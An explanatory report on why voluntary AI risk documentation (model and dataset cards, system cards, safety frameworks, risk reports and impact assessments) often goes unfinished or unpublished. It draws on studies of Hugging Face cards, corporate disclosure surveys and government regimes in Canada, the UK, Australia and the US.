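# Why voluntary AI risk documentation so often goes unfinished or unpublished

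## What is AI risk documentation, and who has promised to produce it?

AI risk documentation is the written record of what an AI system can do, what could go wrong with it, and what its makers or users did about that. It ranges from a one-page form attached to a free model to long technical reports on commercial chatbots. In most of it, an organisation assesses its own system, usually by rules it wrote. Most of it is also voluntary, although some laws now require parts of it.

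### The documents

A datasheet, more recently called a dataset card, describes a dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took the idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The paper lists questions in seven groups, ranging from why someone created the dataset to who will maintain it. The datasheet was meant to help people choose a dataset and to make its creators think harder about their work as they answered. The paper's worked example is Pang and Lee's polarity dataset, a collection of film reviews sorted into positive and negative. Gebru and colleagues had not built that dataset, so they had to mark some answers as unknown. They advised answering as many questions as possible rather than skipping the exercise.

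A model card documents a trained model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a card of one to two pages with nine sections, including intended use, training data, test results and ethical considerations. They most wanted test results broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type, and by combinations of these. They wrote cards for two models, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. They hoped that readers would range from software developers to policymakers and the people a model affects. They wrote that a card need not "reveal proprietary training techniques", and accepted that developers might be unable to describe their training data in any detail.

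*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) reports that model cards spread once the model-sharing site Hugging Face adopted them, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) drew on 32,000 of them. But the template predates general-purpose models, and *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the template has no dedicated place for safety evaluations. A developer could fill in all nine sections without saying whether the model helps people build weapons.

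System cards exist because products rarely consist of one model. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) presented a card on how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed. It explained that model cards could not give the whole picture because an image classifier may be part of a filter for harmful content in one product and part of a recommender in another. Meta wanted both experts and non-experts to understand the card. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have since used the name for a longer report on capabilities, safety tests and safeguards, released with a new model. Anthropic, for example, acknowledged in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. Technical reports on models such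 as GPT-4 can exceed 50 pages, and Winecoff and Bogen (2024) warn in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* that non-technical readers may get little from them.

An impact assessment starts with the people a system could affect, rather than with the model, and covers how badly they could be harmed and what would reduce the harm. Environmental and privacy regulators used the method before it was applied to AI, and Gebru and colleagues asked dataset creators whether they had carried out a data protection impact analysis. One AI example is the European Commission's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which draws on more than 50 academic and industry experts. Organisations use it to assess their own systems. Puhlfürß and colleagues found ethical requirements in it that the other guidelines they reviewed lacked. The first reader is usually the organisation's own management, so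 an assessment can serve much of its purpose without anyone outside seeing it.

A safety framework is a policy in which a company sets out which severe risks it tests for, what thresholds it uses, and what it will do if a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes a threshold for models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate-level technical background make chemical or biological weapons. For that threshold, the company lists its own planned safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic meant the policy partly as an example for other companies, so its readers include competitors and governments as well as staff.

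A risk report is the company's account of how it applied its framework and what it found. Anthropic made these reports a requirement in February 2026 and promises one every three to six months, covering all its public models and the riskiest internal ones. A system card, by contrast, comes with a particular release. An early example of a risk report is the Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6, which the company published in an "external-facing version". Anthropic may cut trade secrets or dangerous details from the public text, but promises to disclose that it made each cut. It commits to outside review only if its oversight trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important details. GovAI welcomes the reports but says they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

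### The promises

Companies have made three main sets of public promises about these documents. The promises differ in what a company must publish, by when, and what it may withhold.

The earliest promise dates from 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced commitments from seven companies. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists them as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text. In the sixth of its eight points, the companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the model's safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and results from adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

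This list is fairly demanding, but its wording is loose. It sets no deadline, so a company that publishes six months after launch has not violated its wording. Companies need to disclose tests of dangerous capabilities only so far as disclosure is "responsible". The commitments cover only models that are more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every flagship model since then is covered, but if it means the day of each release, a company whose new model is second best does not have to publish a report. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Fortune (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

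The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, and these do have a deadline. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, names sixteen signatories: the seven from the White House list plus Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. These sixteen promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework should set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how the company will stay below them, and set out what the company will do if it cannot, up to not developing or deploying the model. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined days before the Paris summit, MLex (2025) reported.

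The deadline covers only the framework. In paragraph VII, signatories also promise to be publicly transparent about how they implement it. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company makes this judgment itself. It should still share fuller details with trusted actors such as its home government, but the public cannot check whether it did. A company could therefore finish a risk assessment, keep it entirely private and remain within the terms. The signatories also reaffirmed that they would report publicly on capabilities and limitations, again without a date.

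The third promise is to report on an organisation's practices as a whole instead of on one model. In 2023, the G7 governments produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima AI Process. They asked the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, to find a way to monitor it. The OECD launched a voluntary questionnaire in February 2025 and a simpler second version in May 2026. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, the new version has seven themes, from risk evaluation to incident management.

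The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires organisations to answer every question and renew their reports at least every twelve months, although the launch announcement only "invited" them to update each year. The OECD publishes each submission in full. Its staff check that no answer is missing and that links work, but not whether the answers are true. An organisation can lose its listing if inaccuracies come to light.

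By 30 November 2026, the OECD's public list held reports from 44 organisations, or 43 if the Canadian telecoms company TELUS and its subsidiary TELUS Digital count as one. Of the 44, 25 filed in 2025 and 35 in 2026, some in both years. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere all filed in 2026, but so did the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in Korea, so the total is a poor guide to how many frontier developers take part.

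### How a document can fail to reach the public

A missing or inadequate document can have at least five different histories.

| Failure | Inside the organisation | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|
| Never started | Nobody opens the template | Nothing |
| Left partly blank | The team stops before the difficult sections | Nothing, or a document with gaps |
| Finished but withheld | Staff have a complete document | Nothing, unless the company mentions it |
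| Published late | The document comes out after launch | Nothing at first, then a document |
| Published and not updated | The system changes and the document does not | A document that may look current |

When a promised report is missing, outsiders may be unable to tell why. This is true even of the Hiroshima framework, which is unusual in having a public list of who promised to report. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) named about 55 organisations that had pledged to complete a report under the new version. Six months later, only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the public list. Mistral AI had pledged and had no report. Amazon had also pledged, but its latest report dated from October 2025. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains that organisations can save an unfinished submission form and return to it later. The public can't see these drafts, so Mistral may have an empty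 form, a half-written one or a complete one awaiting a lawyer's approval. It may also be taking its time. The OECD originally wanted reports by 1 September 2026 for its next review, but has since said it will use those that arrive by 15 January 2027.

The public mostly learns of withheld documents when a company mentions them. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and added that an "internal Capability Report" disclosed these limitations. Readers of the company's policy page would otherwise have had no reason to think that such a report contained them. An organisation may also keep a full internal record but publish a version that leaves out the most relevant parts. Winecoff and Bogen, who reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies, distinguish documentation from transparency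 for this reason.

Blank fields in a published document are hard to interpret. Gebru and colleagues told dataset creators to skip questions that do not apply, so an empty field can mean that the question was irrelevant, that nobody knew the answer, or that somebody knew it and chose not to write it down. Starting late can also leave fields blank. Winecoff and Bogen note that details of how a team developed a system, such as its reviews and the fixes it applied, may be very difficult to reconstruct afterwards. A team that begins writing after launch may be unable to complete the form even if it wants to.

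Staleness is the easiest failure to detect when documents carry dates. Nine of the 25 organisations that filed a Hiroshima report in 2025 had not filed another by 30 November 2026, when all nine reports were more than a year old. The problem is worse for a system that changes every few weeks, and Meta suggested time stamps on its system cards as a partial solution. A time stamp shows when someone last edited the card, but not how much the system has changed since.

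### The same public share from different causes

The share of documents that reach the public is the product of three smaller shares:

public share = share started × share of those finished × share of those published

An outsider who counts public documents can get the same number from two situations that need quite different remedies. Suppose 60% of organisations start a document, half of those finish it, and 40% of the finished documents are published. Then 12% of organisations have a public document (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4). The share is also 12% if only 15% start a document, but all of them finish and 80% publish (0.15 × 1 × 0.8).

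| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Public now | 12% | 12% |
| If every organisation started | 20% | 80% |
| If teams finished all they started | 24% | 12% |
| If organisations published all they finished | 30% | 15% |

A rule requiring organisations to publish finished documents does the most good in the first case and almost none in the second, where the problem is that so few organisations start writing. Giving staff more time to write would double the share made public in the first case but change nothing in the second.

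These figures are based on the assumption that improving one stage doesn't affect the others, which is probably too optimistic. Organisations that start only under pressure may finish less often than the volunteers did. A company that knows it will have to publish whatever it finishes may decide not to finish, or not to start.

The calculation also shows how little a count of public documents can establish. If 12% of documents are public, we know only that each of the three shares is at least 12%. For the Hiroshima pledges, the public share was about 36% in late November 2026. That could be because most of the organisations never opened the form, or because many finished reports were in legal review. Finding out which would require counting drafts and finished documents inside the organisations, through staff surveys, audits or a legal power to demand records.

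Whether a late or outdated document counts as missing depends on the day of the count. A report that appears two months after launch is counted as missing on launch day but not at the end of the year. To account for updates, one can multiply by a fourth share, the proportion of published documents that are still current. Of the 25 organisations that filed a Hiroshima report in 2025, 16 (64%) had filed again by 30 November 2026.

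## How complete is the documentation of openly shared models?

Openly shared models are a good place to start measuring completeness because anyone can inspect their documentation. On Hugging Face, the model card is a text file stored alongside the model, so it becomes public as soon as the developer uploads it. Few finished cards are likely to stay private, so if a card is missing or thin, the developer probably never wrote it or left it incomplete.

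### The position in 2022

*What's documented in AI?* covers 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (42.8%) had a model card. (The paper's text also gives 44.2%, which does not match its counts.) The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

Many of these cards left out whole topics. The researchers identified each card's sections by searching its headings and text for keywords, such as "CO2" for environmental impact.

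| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Only about 7% of all models, including those with no card, had a limitations section (0.428 × 0.174). The share with useful information was probably lower, because a keyword search counts one vague sentence the same as a careful account.

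Popular models were better documented. The cards of the 100 most downloaded models averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards. But even among these, most cards had no limitations section and more than half had no evaluation section.

Software can greatly affect a section's completion rate. Of the 639 cards with an environmental section, 542 (84.8%) appear to have got it from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, tools that train a model and write part of its card. Developers may have written the section themselves in the other 97, which make up 0.3% of all cards studied.

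The gaps were already widening in 2022. After adjusting for model type, the researchers found that the share of cards with a limitations section was falling by about 0.3 percentage points a week, while the share with a training section was rising by about 0.2 points a week.

### The sections that developers skip

Reading model cards by hand gives a better idea of what they contain. For *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2023), Bhat, Coursey and colleagues checked 132 documents against 22 yes-or-no questions based on the original model card proposal. The sample included documents for 50 popular models on Hugging Face, 24 model cards from the code-sharing site GitHub and 28 from companies. The other 30 documents described GitHub models whose developers did not mention model cards.

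Fewer than half of the documents answered 18 of the 22 questions. Only 32% named unsuitable uses for the model, and 35% discussed ethics or bias at all. Fewer than 10% explained how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem, and fewer than 10% supported their statements about one with measurements.

Bhat and colleagues conclude that even developers who adopt model cards commonly skip the ethics sections. Most of the GitHub and company cards did mention ethics, but they rarely went further. One Salesforce card, for example, said that the company had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data, but did not explain which data this meant or whether the company had looked for bias from other sources. Companies can be more precise about a model's limits. Nvidia's card for a model that detects people in images warned that it might miss objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels and might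 struggle in dark lighting.

On Hugging Face, only one of the 50 cards discussed ethics or bias. The site labels every model's description file a "model card" and offers training on how to write one, but its cards were on average no fuller than the GitHub documents that never used the term. The label and the training seem to have achieved little. Bhat and colleagues think that encouragement has to come earlier, while developers are still building the model. They made a tool called DocML that displays the card's sections as a developer works, and tested it with 16 people. Users gave more deliberate thought to ethical concerns, although a short lab study cannot show whether the habit would last. (Interviews with developers about why they skip these sections come later.)

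Dataset cards have a similar gap. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) analysed 7,433 of them on Hugging Face. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% of cards had every section the site suggests, compared with 7.9% of cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Developers wrote the least in the section on considerations for using the data, which is meant to cover social impact, bias and limitations.

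The figures above cover only datasets that have a card. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined a set of connected datasets, models and applications, and found no description file for 34.7% of the 3,338 datasets and 18.4% of the 6,664 models. A model's developer may therefore be unable to describe the training data properly because the dataset's creators never did.

### More cards since 2022, but less in them

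Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* that 67.0% of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face had a model card, up from 42.8% in 2022. The number of models without a card also rose, from about 43,000 to about 610,000, because the site grew so fast.

Automation probably explains part of the increase. Many models on the site are adapted from existing ones, and Laufer and colleagues compared the cards of adapted models with those of their parent models. The adapted models' cards were about half as long on average, and about 30% of adapted models had cards with phrases such as "automatically generated". Software can produce a card when a developer would otherwise have written nothing, but it has no access to what the developer has learned about the model's weaknesses.

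Documentation is most clearly incomplete in the risk sections of model cards. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares a set of cards dating up to 2022 with a set dating up to 2024. In the earlier set, 367 of 4,546 risk-related sections (8%) contained no risk information. In the later set, 54,448 of 64,116 (85%) contained nothing substantive, probably because templates insert the heading and developers leave the section blank.

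The number of cards with substantive risk information grew from about 4,200 to about 9,700, but the total number of cards grew much faster. *RiskRAG* (2025) puts the total at 450,000 in July 2024, about fourteen times the 2022 count, so only about 2% of cards had substantive risk information. *RiskRAG* reports that 86% of cards mention no risks. The remaining 14% is higher than 2% because *RiskRAG* counts every card with a risk heading as mentioning risks. It also reports that only 2,672 of the risk sections were unique.

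It is harder to tell whether developers disclose their training data more or less often than before, because researchers have counted different groups of models:

- *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* reports that 7.1% of 1.92 million models name a training dataset in their metadata, the structured labels attached to a model's page.
- *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 14% of 159,000 models disclosed their training datasets.
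- Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, found dataset information for 39.4% of 97,940 models, but included only models with more than 100 downloads.

Putting these figures in date order would suggest large swings that may not have happened. The best evidence of a trend comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), in which Longpre, Akiki and colleagues used one method to cover June 2020 to August 2025. They took the 200 most downloaded models in each week, 2,875 in all, hired people to check what each one disclosed, and weighted the results by downloads. Up to 2022, 79.3% of downloads went to models whose training data was both disclosed and available. The share fell to 58.5% in 2023, 53.5% in 2024 and 39.8% in 2025.

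Datasets going offline after developers had disclosed them could explain only a small part of that fall, since the share of downloads going to models with undisclosed data rose from 9.8% to 43.1%. Company secrecy can't explain all of it either. Company models made up only 37.0% of downloads in 2025, so at least some of the undisclosed data belonged to models from individuals, communities or other organisations. Many popular models are now compressed or repackaged versions of someone else's, and their uploaders may not know what data the original developer used.

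Language models from well-known developers show a similar trend. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scores 41 of them on how much they disclose about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. From one release to the next in the same family, disclosure fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 out of 24.

The evidence on limitations sections is less certain. Erfan and colleagues found technical limitations documented for 16.7% of their models in 2026, close to the 17.4% of cards in 2022. Their sample excluded models with few downloads, which tend to have worse documentation, so the figure should have been higher if standards had not declined. However, their automated tool probably misses a lot of documentation. It detected no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although such statements are easy to find on Hugging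 Face.

Part of the difficulty is that developers use different headings. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found 97 different section names for usage information alone. They also examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found much higher rates than Erfan and colleagues did: about 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias. Their sample is small and may favour better-known models. They counted even brief mentions, and noted that much of the material on safety and bias was superficial. More than 90% of the same cards covered the model's architecture and its evaluation metrics.

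A model on Hugging Face is more likely to have a card than in 2022, but the card is less likely to contain real information about risks. The most popular models also come with less information about their training data.

### Whether a better card brings more users

Developers would have a selfish reason to complete their cards if doing so attracted users. *What's documented in AI?* includes an experiment that tested whether it does. The researchers chose 42 models from among the 5,000 most downloaded, all dated from 2021 or 2022 and with either no card or one of at most 100 words. One researcher, a Hugging Face employee, wrote new cards for them, which averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team uploaded 26 of the cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. As a control group, they drew 92 models at random from those that met the same conditions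 and left their cards alone.

They then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after each upload. To stop the biggest models from dominating the result, they divided each model's downloads by its own average from before the change. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the group with new cards:

effect = change with new cards − change without new cards

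The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general rise in traffic to the site.

In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for the controls, so the cards had no visible effect. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% for models with new cards (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%). The controls showed no significant change, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.01). Across all 42 models, downloads rose by about 12% on average, before subtracting any change in the controls.

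The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and a holiday lull should have affected the controls too. They also point to the small sample, but the first batch was the larger of the two, and its confidence interval (−1.5% to 5.9%) lies entirely below the second's. The second batch had only 16 models, so a jump in interest in a few of them, for reasons unrelated to their cards, could have produced much of the increase.

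The experiment is weak evidence that documenting a popular but undocumented model can raise its downloads for a few weeks. It provides no evidence about obscure models, which are the most likely to lack a card. It also can't show which part of a card matters, because each model received a whole card at once. If users mainly wanted instructions for running the model, a developer could get the same benefit without documenting its limitations.

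More recent data also leaves open whether better documentation attracts users. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 from Hugging Face. The median card had 451 words for the most downloaded tenth and 234 for the bottom 80%. Popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to papers and source code. Wu and colleagues caution that these differences are not causal, and they did not adjust fully for the developer's reputation. A famous laboratory may write longer cards and would attract more users anyway. In a manual check of 500 models, *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found only a weak link between the completeness of a card and the model's performance.

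The 31 features that Wu and colleagues measured did not include whether a card discusses risks or limitations. They also read 18 popular cards and found text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them, but they did not read a matching set of unpopular cards. It remains unclear whether developers who are frank about a model's faults gain or lose users.

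## How many organisations carry out and publish AI impact assessments?

Hugging Face lists every model it hosts, so researchers can count those without a model card. Nobody has a similar list of impact assessments, most of which are internal documents. The available evidence is what companies write about themselves and what a few governments make their own departments disclose.

### What large companies report

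The broadest study is Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), which covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The researchers collected each company's public documents, such as annual reports, privacy policies and web pages on responsible AI, and used a language model to fill in a survey from them. They instructed the model to answer only where the documents were explicit, and anything that needed interpretation went into a separate notes field. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample. Companies could correct or add to their entries, but the researchers thank only 14 for actively sharing their practices, so nearly all the data comes from published documents.

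On this evidence, 43.7% of the companies publicly communicate an AI strategy, and 836 (28%) report any kind of AI impact assessment. Even if all 836 are among the companies that communicate a strategy, more than a third of that group report no assessment.

The study is inconsistent about the base for two of its most quoted figures, the 11% for environmental assessments and the 7% for human rights assessments. Its page of key statistics lists them under "Of the companies that do", which would make them shares of the 836. In later chapters, they are shares of all 2,972 companies, as in the statement that about eight in nine companies do not report an environmental assessment.

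The later chapters are almost certainly right that the percentages are shares of all companies. If they were shares of the 836 companies, the five would add up to at least 100%, because each of those companies reported at least one of the listed types. They add up to only about 55%. As shares of all companies, they imply that companies reporting any assessment report two types on average, which is plausible. The last column below converts the figures on that basis.

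| Type of assessment | Share of all 2,972 companies | Share of the 836 reporting any |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | 18% | 64% |
| Privacy | 14.5% | 52% |
| Environmental | 11% | 39% |
| Human rights | 7% | 25% |
| Ethical | 5% | 18% |

The two most common types of assessment deal with personal data. EU law requires a data protection assessment for high-risk uses of such data, so some of these companies are probably obeying the law rather than volunteering. Few of the 836 describe what happens after an assessment, and only 28.7% also report a policy to ensure that a human oversees their AI systems.

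Some of the 72% of companies counted as reporting no assessment will have assessments on file that they have never mentioned in public, and others may have mentioned them too vaguely for the language model to count. Some may use AI only for minor tasks that don't need an assessment. The researchers chose mostly large companies, ranking them by market value and number of employees, and found that larger companies report more assessments, so the share of ordinary businesses reporting one is probably lower than 28%. A company also counts as reporting an assessment even if it assesses only one of the systems it uses.

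A company can also be counted in the 28% because of a sentence in its annual report, without publishing an assessment. The share that publish their assessments must be smaller, but the study doesn't measure it, so it doesn't show whether companies mostly fail to start, finish or publish them.

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO caution that a lack of disclosure "does not confirm inaction". Some accounts of the study omit this caution. Even the Foundation's own director of responsible business, Fowler (2026), wrote in *The human cost of the AI governance gap* that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments". The article also presents the data protection and privacy figures as shares of the companies that do assessments, which the arithmetic above rules out. Eco-Business' *Asia demonstrates least transparency on AI safeguards for workers* makes a similar error about another finding.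 Its summary line says that only 7% of Asian firms use AI with adequate safeguards for workers, but the article explains that 7% *disclose* any such safeguards.

Even a company that publishes something about a particular assessment may release only a summary. Meta commissioned the law firm Foley Hoag to assess its impact on human rights in India. In July 2022 it summarised the result in its first annual human rights report but did not release the full assessment. Readers learned that people had complained to the assessors about biased content moderation, and that the assessors had reached no conclusion on whether the bias existed, but they could not check what evidence the assessors had collected. Under the study's method, a company would get the same credit for a summary like this as for the full text.

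### Canada: a duty to assess, but no way to count

Governments can order their own departments to assess AI systems, and they ought to be able to find out which systems those departments have. The share of assessments completed should therefore be easier to measure for governments than for companies.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in place since 2019, requires federal agencies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for the automated decision systems they deploy (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026, *Bureaucratic Silences*). The assessment covers a system's effects on rights, fairness and administrative accountability. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to improve transparency, testing and accountability among senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

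Canadian government departments are supposed to publish their assessments on the government's open data portal, and Scassa writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that "some are" available there. Calculating a publication rate would require knowing how many systems need an assessment, and Canada has no public list of them.

The nearest thing to a denominator is the AI Register, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat announced on 28 November 2025 in *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Das and colleagues counted 409 systems from 42 institutions in it. Dividing the number of published assessments by 409 would be misleading, because the register covers all kinds of AI, including systems still in development. Das and colleagues also found that 86% of the systems were for internal use, and many of these probably don't make the kind of decisions the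 directive covers.

The register also does little to connect systems with their assessments. The fields that Das and colleagues list include a system's users, developer, capabilities, data sources and results, but none records whether the system has an impact assessment. Scassa had recommended linking to the assessments. If the register had a column for a link to each system's assessment, or for the reason none was needed, anyone could calculate the completion rate.

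The Government of Canada attributes the register's gaps to its being an early version, which it calls a "minimum viable product". It compiled the register from existing material, including impact assessments, access to information requests and answers to parliamentary questions, so officials probably had no complete list of the systems departments were using. The government asked the public for suggestions between January and March 2026 and planned to publish the findings in the autumn, according to its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*.

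Das and colleagues doubt that adding entries to the register would be enough. They found that the existing entries describe what a system can do but generally leave out how much discretion staff keep, what training they need and how they handle uncertain results. A person who is refused a benefit would need this information to challenge the decision.

### The United Kingdom: more records once they became compulsory

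The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template in which a public body describes what an algorithmic tool is for, how it works and how it affects decisions about people, so it is closer to a short system card than to an impact assessment. Unlike the Canadian assessment, it was designed for publication from the start, and the government has tried it as both a voluntary and a compulsory standard.

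The UK government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) was voluntary when it began in November 2021. In February 2024 the government announced that it would become mandatory for all central government departments. The government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counts 59 published records in May 2025. Of these, 53 had appeared in the previous 12 months, which leaves about six from the first two and a half years. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The highest count so far is 136 records from 73 public bodies, in Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*.

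This is good evidence that a duty can get documents published, although departments were probably also using more algorithmic tools by 2025, and officials put a lot of work into helping them comply. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to use the standard, explains in the Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* that ministers' backing did not mean teams would "immediately submit their ATRS records". Hess-Rheingans and colleagues had to develop a plan for working with departments.

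By the end of 2025, the government also aimed to publish a record for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March of that year. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that it met this target. But the departments drew up the list of tools themselves, and the article does not give its length. The target left out tools that departments had overlooked or had adopted since March. It also left out arm's-length bodies, the semi-independent organisations attached to departments, even though the requirement applies to them too.

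Some gaps are deliberate. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* acknowledges that publishing certain information could endanger safety, hamper law enforcement, damage someone's commercial interests or help people game the system. These are reasonable grounds for withholding details of a fraud detection tool, for example. But exemptions also make the record harder to audit, because a missing entry could have been withheld on purpose or simply overlooked.

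Compulsory publication also doesn't always give the public useful information. Australian agencies have had to publish a statement on their use of AI since February 2025. The ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) describes how researchers found that many of these statements were hard to locate or not very informative.

### The United States: a rule with a deadline

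The US government has the most detailed of these rules. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies to complete an impact assessment before deploying any "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety.

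The assessment has seven parts: the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its potential effects on privacy and civil rights, a schedule for reassessment, its costs, the results of an independent review, and the signature of the person who accepts the risk. The reviewer must not have helped develop the system but works for the same agency, so the agency is still assessing itself. OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document that they had met this requirement and others, such as testing the system and providing a way to appeal. They had to stop any high-impact use that did not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for instance if meeting it would seriously impede critical operations.

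Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, along with summaries of any waivers. OMB requires them to document their impact assessments but not to publish them. The public can therefore find out from the inventory whether an agency has done an assessment, but usually can't read the assessment.

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* tallies what 41 agencies disclosed in their 2025 inventories. The agencies listed 3,611 AI uses, of which 445 were high-impact. They reported a completed impact assessment for 37 of the high-impact uses (8%) and one in progress for 91 (20%). For the other 317 (71%), they did not state whether an assessment existed.

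The true completion rate is probably well above 8%, partly because agencies began publishing these inventories in January 2026, before the deadline. The 445 systems also include some that agencies had not yet deployed and so did not yet need to assess.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) alone accounts for 215 of the 445 uses. In April it posted an updated inventory with the compliance fields filled in for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The VA says it has met OMB's requirements. If that means it has finished 90 assessments, the government-wide tally of 37 cannot include them all.

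Agencies had also reported far more assessments under the previous administration's rule, which covered "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" uses. By 16 December 2024 they had completed assessments for more than 80% of these uses, according to *AI in Action*, a page from the federal government's council of chief information officers. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched 175 systems that were flagged under the old rule in 2024 and counted as high-impact under the new one in 2025. Agencies probably did assess some of these in 2024 and then left the field blank in 2025. The drop from 80% to 8% therefore reflects how agencies filled in the form more than how much assessment took place.

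Still, paperwork doesn't explain the whole gap. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses agencies had already deployed lacked at least some of the required information. Some agencies openly reported unfinished work. Hansen reported in *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* that the FBI had not completed the impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses, which included biometric matching and vehicle tracking.

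### What agencies did when the deadline came

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the April deadline. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the standards. The VA moved four uses back to an earlier stage or retired them. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed the independent review was unfinished. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had posted no update and did not reply.

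Government shutdowns may have contributed to the delay. The administration had already cited a 43-day shutdown in 2025 when it postponed the inventories, and a partial shutdown was limiting Homeland Security's operations when the deadline passed. Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that this was no excuse, since agencies had known the date for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

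Other agencies met the deadline partly by reclassifying AI uses as not high-impact. The Department of Energy reclassified its only two deployed high-impact uses, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which left it with no deployed uses that needed an assessment. This may have been correct, since both were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant. The Environmental Protection Agency also reclassified a records management system.

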